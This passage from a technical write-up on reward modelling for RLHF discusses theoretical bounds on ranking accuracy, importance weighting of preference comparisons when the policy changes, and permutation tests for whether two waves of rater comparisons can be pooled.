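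Their Theorem 6.8 explains why both reward gaps and connectivity should matter. A fitted reward ranks two responses correctly if the error in their gap is smaller than the true gap. Suppose 90 percent of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1, and the mean squared error in the fitted gaps is 0.05. Errors of 1 or more can then affect at most 5 percent of pairs, so the model ranks at least 85 percent correctly. Higher connectivity lowers the bound on the mean squared error and so raises this minimum.

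The experiment supports this explanation only loosely. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest gaps, which could explain why it came second. PKU-SafeRLHF has both smaller gaps and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF, yet its accuracy was no lower. With four datasets and two explanatory quantities, it's hard to tell how well the theory would predict results on another dataset.

### Responses from a changed policy

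Reinforcement learning changes the responses even if the prompts stay the same. Ackermann and colleagues adapt the reward model to the new responses by weighting the old comparisons. If $\pi_0$ is the language model that wrote the compared responses and $\pi$ is the current one, the weight of a comparison is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)\,\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)\,\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}.$$

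Responses that the current model would be more likely to write therefore get more weight. The rater's choice probability cancels out of the formula because it is the same under both models, assuming that raters would still judge the same pair in the same way.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the weighted estimate approaches the best-fitting reward for the current model's responses. If no weight exceeds $W$, both terms in the ordinary generalization bound are multiplied by $W$. With 10,000 comparisons and $W=10$, the square-root term rises from 0.058 to 0.58, almost as large as the loss of a model that gives every choice a probability of 0.5. Bringing it back to 0.058 would take 100 times as many comparisons.

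Weights for long responses can be much larger than 10. Suppose the current model gives each token, or word fragment, a 5 percent higher probability than the original model did. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their experiments with language models, which would turn 17,000 into 1.01. This keeps the variance low but brings back bias, so Theorem 1 does not cover the method they tested.

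The method still improved results. When summarizing Reddit posts, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for standard RLHF. On chatbot instructions, the gains were about 3 points. An existing reward model, rather than people, labeled the training data and judged the results.

Much of the improvement may come from the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, rather than from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues also changed this penalty, so that each training stage starts from the latest model instead of the original one. In a single run on the summarization task, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7 percent.

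A developer could also apply the weights to test comparisons to estimate accuracy on the current model's responses. This similarly reduces precision. If a tenth of 2,000 test comparisons have a weight of 5.5 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 615 unweighted comparisons. Collecting 615 new comparisons of current responses would give the same precision and would also reflect any change in the raters.

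### Testing whether waves are exchangeable

Before pooling two waves of comparisons, a developer can use a permutation test to check whether they are exchangeable. The test starts with a measure of how much the waves differ, such as the difference in a reward model's accuracy. The developer then shuffles the wave labels many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the waves are exchangeable, the real labels are no more special than the shuffled ones. With $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

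$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

For example, if 19 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real difference, the p-value is 0.02. The test is valid at any sample size and does not assume a Bradley-Terry model. However, the reward model must not have been trained more on one wave than on the other, since it would then be more accurate on that wave even without drift. The developer can avoid this by training it on comparisons from other raters who took part in both waves.

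The developer must also shuffle the right units, which in the invented dataset are each rater's two blocks of 100 comparisons. Every rater took part in both waves, so the developer can toss a coin for each rater and swap the two blocks if it lands heads. If the model's accuracy is around 75 percent and differs between the waves only by chance, the average difference over 50 raters has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so a drop of 2 points would give a p-value of about 0.02.

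When each wave has its own raters, the developer has to shuffle raters, keeping each rater's comparisons together. With five raters in each wave, there are 252 ways to divide the ten into two groups of five. If the model is less accurate for every second-wave rater than for any first-wave rater, only one of the 252 divisions gives such a large drop, so the one-sided p-value is $1/252$, or 0.004. Shuffling individual comparisons instead can produce far too many false positives. If each wave had 25 raters with 200 comparisons each, and accuracy varied between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test at the 5 percent level would find a difference more than half the time when none existed.

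A significant result does not show what caused the difference, and the test can miss changes that don't affect its measure. For example, if raters come to value length more in coding answers and less in medical ones, overall accuracy may stay the same. The developer could check for this shift by also testing the fitted weight for length within each topic.

For Community Alignment, a permutation test that shuffles wave labels only among people with the same education could in principle help separate the effects of wave and education. But the first wave had only about 15 people with at most a secondary education, and the second had about 100. If accuracy again varies between people by 10 points, the two groups would have to differ by about 6 points to reach significance. Recruiting people of every education level in both waves would have made the effects much easier to separate.
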